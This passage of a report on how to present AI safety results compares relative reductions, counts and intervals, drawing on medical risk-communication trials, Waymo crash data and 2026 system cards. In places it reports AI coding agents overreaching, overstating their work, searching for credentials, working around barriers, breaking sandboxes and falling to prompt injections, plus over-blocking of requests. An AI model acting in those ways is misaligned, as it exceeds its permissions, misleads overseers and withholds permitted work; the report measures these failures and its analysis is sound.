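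Assuming that rates would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was better at predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, it correctly predicted 12 of 13 large rises and falls in disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts.

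To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with what it had actually done. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Developers can improve the simulation, but they can't stop the real rate from changing. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time. A forecast for one week may therefore be wrong for the next quarter.

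The method also can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would almost always look safe in an ordinary test, so they estimate each prompt's probability of producing a failure rather than recording whether it did. They do this either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

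They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Prompts | Exponent | Highest failure probability |
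|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

In practice they fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They can then calculate the chance of at least one failure while allowing each prompt its own probability:

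chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were less accurate. Those made from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. An error of 20 times can change a decision, because an expected count of 0.05 means a 5% chance of at least one incident, while an expected count of 1 means a 63% chance.

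The simpler method also underestimated the risk from the most dangerous prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the paper's method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a developer think a release is safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, so their method doesn't cover attackers who adapt or users who find new applications. Their largest extrapolations were to about a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. A developer with a few thousand test prompts and billions of real ones would have to extrapolate much further.

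### A range for the million tasks

The estimate of 13 harmful incidents a month for Astra needs a range because every input is uncertain. For each input, the table gives the factor by which the true value could plausibly be higher or lower.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated severity-3 flags per million tasks | 627 | 448 to 878 | 1.4 |
| Real rate ÷ simulated rate | 1 | 0.31 to 3.2 | 3.2 |
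| Tasks a month | 1 million | 0.8 to 1.25 million | 1.25 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 20% | 10% to 40% | 2 |
| Share of those that end in harm | 10% | 5% to 20% | 2 |
| **Harmful incidents a month** | **13** | **3 to 61** | **4.9** |

The first factor is the chance variation in 34 flags. The second comes from OpenAI's median forecasting error of 1.5-fold. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, 95% are smaller than about 3.2-fold. That figure is probably too low for coding agents, because OpenAI measured the error on ChatGPT conversations and a 21-fold miss would be very unlikely under such a curve. The other three ranges are assumptions.

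Multiplying all five factors together would give a range from 0.6 to 280, but that would require every input to be at its extreme at once. If the errors are independent, they combine as:

combined factor = e^√(log²1.4 + log²3.2 + log²1.25 + log²2 + log²2) ≈ 4.9

The relative difference between the models is much more certain than either count. Sol's estimate is 27 incidents. If the last four inputs are the same for both models, any error in them changes both counts by the same proportion, so Astra would have 53% fewer incidents whether its own count was 3 or 61. That percentage is still subject to chance variation in the flags.

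The table also shows that checking whether the simulated rate holds in the organisation's own use would help most. If the organisation knew that it did, the range would narrow to about 4 to 36. Knowing the exact number of tasks would hardly change the range.

### Weighting by severity

A count treats all incidents alike unless someone weights them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues recommend the approach of safety engineers, who define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity:

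expected loss = sum over severity levels of (expected incidents × average loss per incident)

They also recommend adjusting a benchmark's failure rate for how common the requests it tests are in real use, and calculate that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in adjusted risk. In another example, Yu and colleagues convert failure rates into money and estimate that a medium-sized platform would lose roughly $10,000 a year.

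The choice of severity weights can determine the result. OpenAI's severity scale ranks flags but doesn't establish how many mild flags are as bad as one at severity 3. The table compares Astra and Sol under different weights.

| Weight of a severity-3 flag (milder flag = 1) | Astra's reduction in weighted flags | Severity 3 as a share of Astra's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 32% | 4% |
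| 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 82% |

If serious overreach gets a low weight, a weighted total of incidents mostly measures how often the models overstate their work. With a high weight, it mostly measures serious overreach. A weighted total is also the same for a thousand losses of $10 as for a 1% chance of losing $1 million, since the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. Reporting a separate count for each severity level avoids both problems.

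### 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It described such conversations as extremely rare. The Decoder multiplied the percentage by roughly 800 million weekly users and reported that 1.2 million people could be affected. The IET, a professional body for engineers, called the percentages "tiny" but added that they could amount to more than a million people in a typical week.

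Both descriptions are accurate, but neither gives the number of failures. The 1.2 million are people who raised the subject, not people whom ChatGPT answered badly. Readers can't estimate the failures from this number and the 65% to 80% reductions in undesired responses from OpenAI's update, because OpenAI didn't publish the old failure rate in real traffic. A 65% reduction would cut the number of people receiving an undesired response each week from 24,000 to 8,400 if the old rate was 2% of the 1.2 million, but from 1,200 to 420 if it was 0.1%.

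The count of 1.2 million is also uncertain. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly affect the results. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million, though the system will also have missed some people. Adding this weekly count to the counts for other problems would double-count users who show signs of more than one. Multiplying it by 52 to get a yearly figure could count many of the same people several times.

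### Self-driving cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, publishes its safety results in several formats. Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers, and also gave the result as an 85% reduction, a rate 6.8 times lower and an estimated 17 fewer injuries over 7.1 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives this as an 82% reduction. The remaining figures in the table are derived from these.

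| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 7.1 million | 271 million |
| Injury crashes expected with human drivers | 20 | about 1,030 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | 3 | about 185 |
| Crashes avoided | 17 | 841 |
| Relative reduction | 85% | 82% |

The number of crashes avoided grew almost 50-fold while the relative reduction shrank slightly, so the growth came mainly from driving more miles. Waymo's own crashes rose about 60-fold for the same reason. The 85% reduction in 2023 was based on little evidence, because Waymo's cars had been in only about three injury crashes by then.

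*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported the same pattern in Los Angeles, where Waymo's crashes tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. A headline about either trend alone would be accurate, but the two headlines would give readers opposite impressions.

Waymo's safety website now shows crashes per million miles with 95% confidence intervals, next to percentages and counts such as "93% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries (87 fewer)". Other figures vary with which crashes are included and who counts them. Quartz (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Quartz also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads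 that Waymo has already mapped, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

To count crashes as avoided, Waymo has to assume that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, Waymo avoided fewer crashes than it estimates. Likewise, Astra avoids 719 flags per million tasks only if Sol would otherwise have done those tasks. If people give Astra work that nobody would have done before, its failures on that work add to the total.

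### Objections to publishing counts

"13 harmful incidents a month" sounds like a measurement, but some of its inputs are guesses. Publishing the range and the inputs mostly solves this problem, because anyone with a better figure for one input can replace it. Leaving out the count doesn't remove the uncertainty, because readers who see only the failure rate still have to guess the other inputs to judge the harm.

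Developers may also want to keep their volume of use secret from competitors. They can still publish the break-even growth and the expected failures per million tasks, which customers can scale to their own use. But the public can't work out the total harm from these figures without at least a rounded volume. Journalists could turn OpenAI's 0.15% into a number of people only because they had an estimate of ChatGPT's weekly users.

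A large number of incidents can also mostly reflect how many people use a service. Suppose one service has 800 million users and seriously harms 0.01% of them in a year, while another has a million users and harms 1%. The first harms 80,000 people and the second 10,000, although the second is 100 times as dangerous to each user. Someone choosing between the two should compare the rates of harm. A regulator trying to prevent the most harm has reason to look at the larger service too, because halving its rate would spare 40,000 people, four times as many as shutting down the smaller one.

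## Experiments on how readers judge the formats

Two accurate figures for the same change can lead readers to different beliefs and choices. Medical researchers have studied this for decades by describing one treatment effect in several formats and comparing people's answers. Their experiments measure different things that are easy to confuse: understanding (whether readers can work out the right numbers), perceived size (how large the effect seems to them) and persuasion (whether they would accept or recommend the treatment). A format can persuade people without helping them, so some researchers also look at the quality of the decision, for instance by checking whether it fits what the person cares about.

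### The Cochrane review

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) combines 35 studies, with 83 comparisons between formats. Some participants were health professionals and others were members of the public. Because the studies used different questionnaires, the reviewers converted the results to standardised differences:

standardised difference = (average score with one format − average score with the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

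If scores follow a bell curve, a standardised difference of 0.66 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 75% of the other group. At 0.02 the figure is 51%, which is practically no difference. In the table, a positive number means the format named first scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
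| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

People understood relative reductions about as well as absolute ones, but found them more persuasive. They understood numbers needed to treat less well than either of these. The table also shows that an effect seemed much smaller when stated as a number needed to treat than as an absolute reduction, although the two formats were about equally persuasive.

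The 95% interval around the 0.02 runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so one format could still be moderately easier to understand. *Evidence based risk communication systematic review*, which covers 91 studies of patients and healthy volunteers, concludes that people answered more accurately when given absolute reductions. It agrees that presenting numbers needed to treat reduced understanding.

None of the studies in Cochrane's review involved policy makers, and none measured behaviour. Participants said what they would do, usually about an imaginary illness. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality and searched only up to October 2007. The review didn't compare odds ratios or expected counts with the other formats, so the evidence for the warning about odds ratios still comes from cases like the heart-referral study that the press misread.

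A Cochrane review of studies found that people understood frequencies ("100 of 1,000") better than percentages, with a standardised difference of 0.69. But those studies were about diagnostic and screening tests, where readers have to combine several probabilities, so they don't establish that "7 in 10,000 tasks" is clearer than "0.07% of tasks".

*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review covering 101 studies of lay readers. It reports strong evidence that effects seem larger in relative terms, and moderate to strong evidence that relative figures change people's intentions more. The review can rate evidence as "strong" with as few as two good findings that agree, and it had only two on perceived size.

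Benda and colleagues also found that wording affects how readers judge risks within the absolute format. People worried less about a side effect when they read that it would affect 3 more people in 100, on top of 10, than when they read "13 in 100" and "10 in 100". By analogy, readers might worry less about "7.2 extra flags per 10,000 tasks" than about "13.5 flags per 10,000 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.3 for GPT-6 Astra". Differences also seemed larger in charts that showed only the people affected than in charts that showed everyone. A bar chart of 73 and 34 flags leaves out the tasks without flags. If the chart also showed the 54,218 tasks, both bars would be almost invisible.

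None of the studies they reviewed tested ways of showing uncertainty, so they offer no guidance on how readers would use a confidence interval.

### Choosing statins

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, tested whether people's choices matched their own values. Persuading more people to take a drug isn't necessarily an improvement, because people can reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

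Carling and colleagues recruited 2,978 people online and asked them to imagine having high cholesterol. Participants rated how bad it would be to develop heart disease, to pay $50 a month and to take a pill every day. The researchers subtracted the ratings for cost and pills from the rating for heart disease, so a higher score meant a person had more reason to want the drug. Each participant then saw the benefit of statins in one of six formats, chosen at random, and decided whether to take them. The benefit was always a 30% reduction in a ten-year risk of 6%, which is 1.8 percentage points, or one case prevented per 56 people treated.

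| Format | Chose statins | Said they understood it well | Preferred it after seeing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 74% | 78% | 30% |
| Absolute reduction | 51% | 73% | 5% |
| Number needed to treat | 55% | 76% | 10% |
| Percentages with and without statins | 53% | 78% | 20% |
| Tablets needed to prevent one case | 55% | 75% | 3% |
| Whole numbers of people | 52% | 86% | 31% |

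The five absolute formats produced similar choices. The relative reduction raised the share who chose statins by about 20 percentage points, whatever people's values were. At the lower quartile of the value scores, the predicted share was 66% with the relative reduction and 46% with the absolute formats. At the upper quartile, it was 84% and 63%. So people with fairly little reason to want statins were slightly more likely to choose them after seeing the relative reduction (66%) than people with much more reason were after seeing an absolute format (63%).

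In all six formats, people with higher scores chose statins more often, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. The trial therefore found no format that matched people's values best. The format affected the decision about as much as a large difference in values did, but the trial can't show whether 74% or 53% is closer to the share who would choose statins with perfect understanding. Carling and colleagues tentatively favour whole numbers of people, because participants said they understood this format best and were most satisfied with it.

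Asking readers which format they like is a poor way to choose one. In the 770-person pilot for this trial, 51% preferred the relative reduction, although there too it pushed people towards statins regardless of their values (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2008, *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*).

The main trial ended with about 500 people per format instead of the planned 750 or more. The shortfall hardly matters for a gap of 20 points, but the trial could have missed small differences among the absolute formats. The participants were also unusually well educated (nearly two thirds had at least 17 years of education), but the relative figure still swayed them.

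### A reduction of 10% or 60%

If readers understand relative risk reductions, a larger reduction should persuade more of them to accept a treatment. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, tested this in interviews with 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over. The interviewers told each person about a daily pill that would reduce the risk of a heart attack by a randomly chosen 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%.

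When the pill prevented 10% of heart attacks, 49% of people accepted it. At every higher figure, between 58% and 60% did. People were therefore no more likely to accept a pill that prevented 60% of heart attacks than one that prevented 20%.

The researchers also told about half the participants that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. The pill would prevent between 1 and 6 of those deaths, depending on how effective it was. These participants accepted the pill about as often as those who didn't know the baseline (57% against 58%). Their acceptance rose from 50% for the weakest drug to 64% for the strongest, but Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that knowing the baseline had made them more sensitive to the drug's effect. Publishing a baseline lets readers calculate an absolute difference, but many may not do so.

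Three quarters of the participants said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and they were more likely to accept the pill. Their saying so evidently doesn't prove that they used the number when deciding.

Another problem with numbers needed to treat is that a better treatment has a smaller number. In an earlier study with a similar design, cited by Sorensen and colleagues, an average of 80% accepted a drug when its benefit was given as a number needed to treat. Fewer accepted it when the benefit was given as a relative reduction, which is the opposite of Cochrane's result. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that small differences between the scenarios explain this, and that people who can't make sense of an effect rely on details they do understand, such as the disease or the price. People with higher incomes accepted the Danish pill more often, which suggests that they had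 noticed the cost.

Each participant saw only one figure, so they had nothing to compare it with. Readers who see that Astra had 53% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer, can at least tell which reduction is larger, but readers who see only one of these figures may react in much the same way to either.

### Doubling a small risk

Most of these trials describe a benefit, but Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, also tested an added harm, which is closer to a report that a new AI model fails more often. They interviewed 952 adults in Michigan by telephone about a friend who could take a drug to prevent a crippling bone disease. At first, 67% would have recommended the drug.

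Some participants then heard that the drug would "double her risk of breast cancer". Others heard that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Recommendations fell by more than two thirds among those who heard "double", and by less among those who heard the numbers.

The interviewers also told participants that the drug would reduce the risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. With these figures, the drug prevents 30 cases of heart disease for every case of breast cancer it causes. Participants who heard both effects in absolute terms were twice as likely to recommend the drug as those who heard both in relative terms. The two effects sound about equally large in relative terms, because one risk doubles and the other roughly halves.

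Hembroff and colleagues think that people who don't know the baseline supply their own estimate, and that most people overestimate the risk of cancer. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes surveys in which people overestimated deaths from very rare causes, such as botulism, by a factor of almost 100, and underestimated deaths from very common causes by a factor of nearly 10. "Twice as likely" may therefore mislead most when the event is rare, because readers double a baseline that is already far too high.

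Readers can also misjudge a baseline described in words. EU guidelines reserve "very rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. Moore and colleagues report that in four studies with over 750 participants, people who read this label overestimated the frequency at least 400-fold. Writers also disagree about what the words mean. OpenAI described conversations with signs of suicidal planning as "extremely rare" when they involved 0.15% of users a week, or 1 in 667. A side effect with that frequency would be "uncommon" under the EU guidelines, two categories above "very rare".

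### Patients and professionals

Some patients facing a real treatment decision changed their answer when the format changed. Ralston, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, questioned 160 patients who were considering treatment at a clinic in Edinburgh. A clinician first told each patient the relative reduction in fractures and asked whether they would accept the treatment, then gave the absolute reduction and asked again. Of the 160 patients, 38 (23.7%) accepted the treatment after hearing the relative figure but declined it after hearing the absolute one.

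The patients who changed their minds had less to gain from treatment, because their average five-year fracture risk was 9.0%, compared with 12.5% for the others. If a drug cut both risks by 40%, it would prevent 3.6 fractures per 100 patients in the lower-risk group and 5 in the higher-risk group. The relative reduction would be 40% for both groups, so only the absolute reduction could help patients see this difference.

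Ralston and colleagues did not randomise the order of the figures. Every patient heard the relative figure first, and some might have changed their minds simply because the clinician asked twice. A fairer test would give half the patients the absolute figure first.

The format also influences health professionals, and Cochrane found no overall difference between them and the public. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* describes a survey in which 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that reduced their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% of another group would take a drug that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions describe a risk that falls from 2% to 1%. But the second is about avoiding death rather than dying, gives the baseline and leaves out the relative reduction, so the survey can't show which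 of these differences mattered most. AI developers face the same choice of framing when they report either the attacks that succeeded or the attacks that failed.

Readers can misunderstand absolute numbers too. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro an invented gum disease scenario. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. With ordinary treatment it would be 3, and with added antibiotics 2. About half the dentists read these numbers, while the rest read that the baseline was 4% and that the treatments reduced it by 25% and 50%. All the dentists then estimated how many patients in 100 each treatment would prevent from losing several teeth. The correct answers are 1 and 2.

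Only 31% of the dentists given absolute numbers and 25% of those given relative reductions got both answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many in the relative group answered 25 and 50, as if the percentages applied to all patients. Common wrong answers in the absolute group were 97 and 98. These dentists credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway.

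Dentists who saw absolute numbers also rated the treatment's benefit higher, at 6.1 out of 10 compared with 4.5 for treatment without antibiotics. This is the reverse of the usual pattern. Nadanovsky and colleagues had not expected the difference and doubt that it is meaningful. It may have arisen because some dentists thought the treatment had saved 97 patients in 100.

A reader could make the same mistake with the Astra comparison. Astra finished 54,184 tasks without a severity-3 flag and Sol finished 54,145, so switching models accounts for a net difference of only 39 tasks. If a report gives only Astra's successes, readers may credit the new model with all 54,184.

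### The "1 in X" format

People tend to judge a risk as larger when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". In a survey of 2,500 people for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants rated several risks of dying from the disease on a scale from 0 to 100. Each saw the risks as percentages or in one of three frequency formats. The format affected the ratings at every level of risk, but more at 5% than at 1%, so it may matter less for the very small risks that are more typical of AI failures.

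Pighin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the format also changes choices when people can lose money. In four online studies, they gave each of 1,039 participants about £1. Participants could either give up part of the money for certain or enter a lottery in which they might lose all of it. Fewer people chose the lottery when they read the chance of losing as "1 in X". This was still true when the lottery was a slightly better bet, so the format cost some people money on average. The effect disappeared when the lottery was a much better bet.

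The "1 in X" format may raise people's estimates of small probabilities but lower their estimates of large ones, as it did in an experiment described in *From numerical to empathy*.

The number needed to harm has the "1 in X" form, as in "one extra flag per 1,390 tasks". The "1 in X" studies suggest that this wording would alarm readers more than "7.2 extra flags per 10,000 tasks", but in Cochrane's results, effects seemed smaller as numbers needed to treat than as absolute reductions. The "1 in X" studies asked about how often something happens, while Cochrane's results concern a difference between two risks. A trial would have to test the number needed to harm itself to show which effect is stronger.

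The "1 in X" format is also awkward for comparing two failure rates. Sol's rate is 1 in 743 tasks and Astra's is 1 in 1,595, so the safer model has the larger number. Readers can compare the rates directly when they share a denominator, as in 13.5 per 10,000 tasks for Sol and 6.3 per 10,000 for Astra.

### The pill scare of 1995

On 19 October 1995, the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills carried about twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. The media covered the warning extensively.

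The doubled risk was still small. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a later study of France, attributes 1,167 clots and nine early deaths a year to the newer types of pill. More than four million French women were taking combined pills, so this is about 3 clots a year per 10,000 users of any combined pill. The rate among women on the newer types would be higher. Britain in 1995 had a different mix of pills and users, so the French figures are only a rough guide to the scale there.

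The Independent reported that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996. A study published by the Office for National Statistics suggested that one in twenty women on the pill may have stopped because of the warning. The Independent also reported a much higher figure from the abortion provider BPAS, that 41% of women stopped immediately. BPAS presumably based this on women who came to its clinics, who would be more likely than other pill users to have stopped.

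Comparing two months can't establish the cause, partly because abortions vary with the season. *Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) therefore looked for a sudden change at the date of the warning and used other years to allow for seasonal patterns. It estimates that conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status accounted for most of the increase.

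This is good evidence, though not proof, that the warning caused unintended pregnancies. Del Bono and colleagues had to estimate conception dates and could not tell which women had heard the news. Ann Furedi, director of the Birth Control Trust, told The Independent that nobody could "categorically prove" the link but that there was no other convincing explanation.

The evidence that the relative format was to blame is much weaker. No comparable group of women received the same warning in absolute numbers, so the scare can only show the effect of the warning as a whole. Officials advised women to finish their current cycle of pills and then see a doctor, but many ignored this. Better advice might have prevented some pregnancies even if every newspaper had still written "double".

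Sources also disagree on whether the risk doubled. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved it. According to *A Tale as Old as Time*, however, three major studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk by the end of 1998, while three sponsored ones had not. Even if the risk had doubled, readers would still have needed to know the baseline risk.

Something similar happened in France after a pill scare in 2012. *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France* reports that pill use dropped substantially and that most of the women who stopped taking it switched to condoms, other barrier methods or natural methods.

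In both countries, the harm came from what women did instead of taking the pill. Customers who abandon an AI model because of one alarming ratio also have to use something else. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, but fewer than half as many severity 3 flags. A headline about only the credential searches could lead some customers to return to Sol, which had a greater number of serious failures.

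### Purchasers and officials

There is little direct evidence about people who make decisions for an organisation or a country. Moore and colleagues cite research in which relative figures influenced health-care purchasers, hospital doctors, general practitioners and pharmacists more than absolute differences or numbers needed to treat did. Purchasers are the closest of these groups to a company choosing an AI model, because they buy on behalf of many people.

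Most research on officials has not tested how they judge these formats. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* includes a trial in Canadian public health departments that compared access to a research database with tailored emails and with help from a specialist adviser. The trial can show whether officials use research, but not whether "half as many" misleads them. Riera, Latorraca and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, recommend absolute risks over relative ones for both managers and the public, but they draw on Cochrane's review, which included no policy makers.

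### From patients to people who decide about AI

Some of these findings probably apply to AI. Doctors, dentists and highly educated volunteers all misjudged simple figures, so engineers and regulators are likely to misjudge them too. Readers have less everyday experience of AI failures than of heart attacks or cancer, so if they fill in a missing baseline from their preconceptions, two people who read "half as many severity-3 flags" could imagine rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. As in the experiments, readers may also respond weakly to the size of an effect, especially when they don't know what a severity-3 flag is.

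The size of the effects is less likely to transfer. In most trials, people saw one number and answered within minutes. A release committee has several days, a full set of results and colleagues who can check the arithmetic. The "1 in X" effect also disappeared when one bet was clearly better, which suggests that format matters most in close decisions. Members of the public who see only OpenAI's "roughly half as many flags" are in a position much more like the trial participants'.

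The main difference is the number of people affected. A patient decides only for themselves, so a benefit of 1 in 1,000 may not be worth a daily pill. An AI developer's decision affects millions of tasks, and a difference of 0.07 percentage points means 719 flags per million. Ralston and colleagues point out that a small absolute benefit to each patient can still matter to a whole population. Medical researchers mainly worry that relative figures make people too enthusiastic. For a developer or regulator, an absolute difference per task could be more misleading than a relative figure if it makes a large total look negligible.

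Patients also bear the consequences of their own choices, so researchers can judge those choices by comparing them with the patients' values. AI developers and officials decide mostly for other people, and a company may profit from a release that exposes its users to harm, so a decision could match the decision-maker's own values and still be bad.

An experiment could test these guesses. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, used a suitable design with 1,169 Danes. Each person saw the effect of a heart drug in one format and made a choice, then saw four formats and a picture together and chose again. A good format leads people to the same choice they make with full information.

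For AI, researchers could show procurement staff the results for Sol and Astra in one format, state a price difference and ask which model they would buy. They could then reveal the counts and ask again. To measure understanding, they could ask how many flags to expect from each model in a million similar tasks (1,346 and 627). Half the participants should see a new model that fails more often than the old one, because people may react differently to an added harm. About 80 people per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the statin trial. Detecting a shift half that size would take nearly 400 people per format, and it would be hard to recruit that many regulators.

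## What AI developers' safety reports give and leave out

The format of a result affects how people judge it, so it matters which figures developers publish. The examples here come from 2026 releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and compare a new model with an older one. This small selection includes nothing from xAI or the Chinese developers, so it can't show how common any practice is in the industry.

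Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary that describes most safety results in words. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November release. The table lists results from both, along with some from OpenAI's Astra card and Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It includes only the written statement of each result, and charts or detailed tables may add more.

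| Comparison | Form of the result | Both rates? | Unit and sample | Interval | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra v. GPT-5.6 Sol, severity-3 flags (OpenAI) | Counts, rates and relative reduction | Yes | 54,218 tasks | None | Weak guide to use outside OpenAI |
| Astra v. GPT-5.6 Sol, workplace tests (OpenAI) | Rates | Yes | Tasks, number not given | None | Deliberately adversarial |
| Astra v. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks (OpenAI) | Rates within 15 attempts | Yes | Scenarios, with 1,810 attacks in all | None | None |
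| Gemini 3.8 Flash v. 3.7 Flash, multilingual violations (Google) | Difference in points | No | Prompts, number not given | None | Some variation expected |
| Opus 5.5 v. Opus 5, harmless responses (Anthropic's summary) | "Slightly lower" | No | Single-turn requests, number not given | None | None |
| Opus 5.5 v. Opus 5, election integrity (Anthropic's summary) | "Slightly lower" | No | Not given | "Within the margin of error" | None |
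| Fable 5.2 v. Fable 5.1, blocked requests (Pogorelec) | Relative reduction | No | Requests, number not given | None | Early testing |

Readers can calculate all five measures from any of the three OpenAI results, because each gives both rates. Only the first gives the counts needed to calculate a confidence interval. OpenAI publishes 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts in the same card, and notes that a worse score on hateful image requests is not statistically significant. It could have given an interval for the coding comparison just as easily.

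The Fable result lacks a baseline, so it could mean one fewer block in every 91 requests (if Fable 5.1 blocked 2% of them) or in every 9,100 (if it blocked 0.02%). Pogorelec's article gives fuller figures for a test of hacking ability. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. From those rates, readers can calculate that Mythos 5.2 found 10% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 and missed 44% fewer.

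The reductions for each type of request do reveal something about the old model. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two categories account for all the blocks, and s is the share of the old blocks that were in cybersecurity, then:

60 × s + 40 × (1 − s) = 55, so s = 0.75

About three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were therefore in cybersecurity. But fewer blocks are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop dangerous requests. Anthropic says they are as robust as before. Checking this would require knowing the share of dangerous requests each version blocked.

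### OpenAI's overview and its card

OpenAI's short overview of Astra's safety makes seven points, but only one, the "roughly half as many flags" that journalists repeated, gives a figure comparing Astra's failures with Sol's. The overview describes most of the other improvements with words such as "significantly", although the card has figures for the same claims.

| Claim in the overview | Figures in the card (Astra v. Sol) |
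|---|---|
| "Roughly half as many flags" | 34 v. 73 flags in 54,218 tasks |
| "Significantly more robust to prompt injections" | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% v. 27.0% of scenarios |
| "Significantly less likely" to take misaligned actions | 3.0% v. 8.0% with the default approval policy, 3.4% v. 18.8% without it |
| "Stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" | Worked around a barrier in 19% v. 64% of runs |

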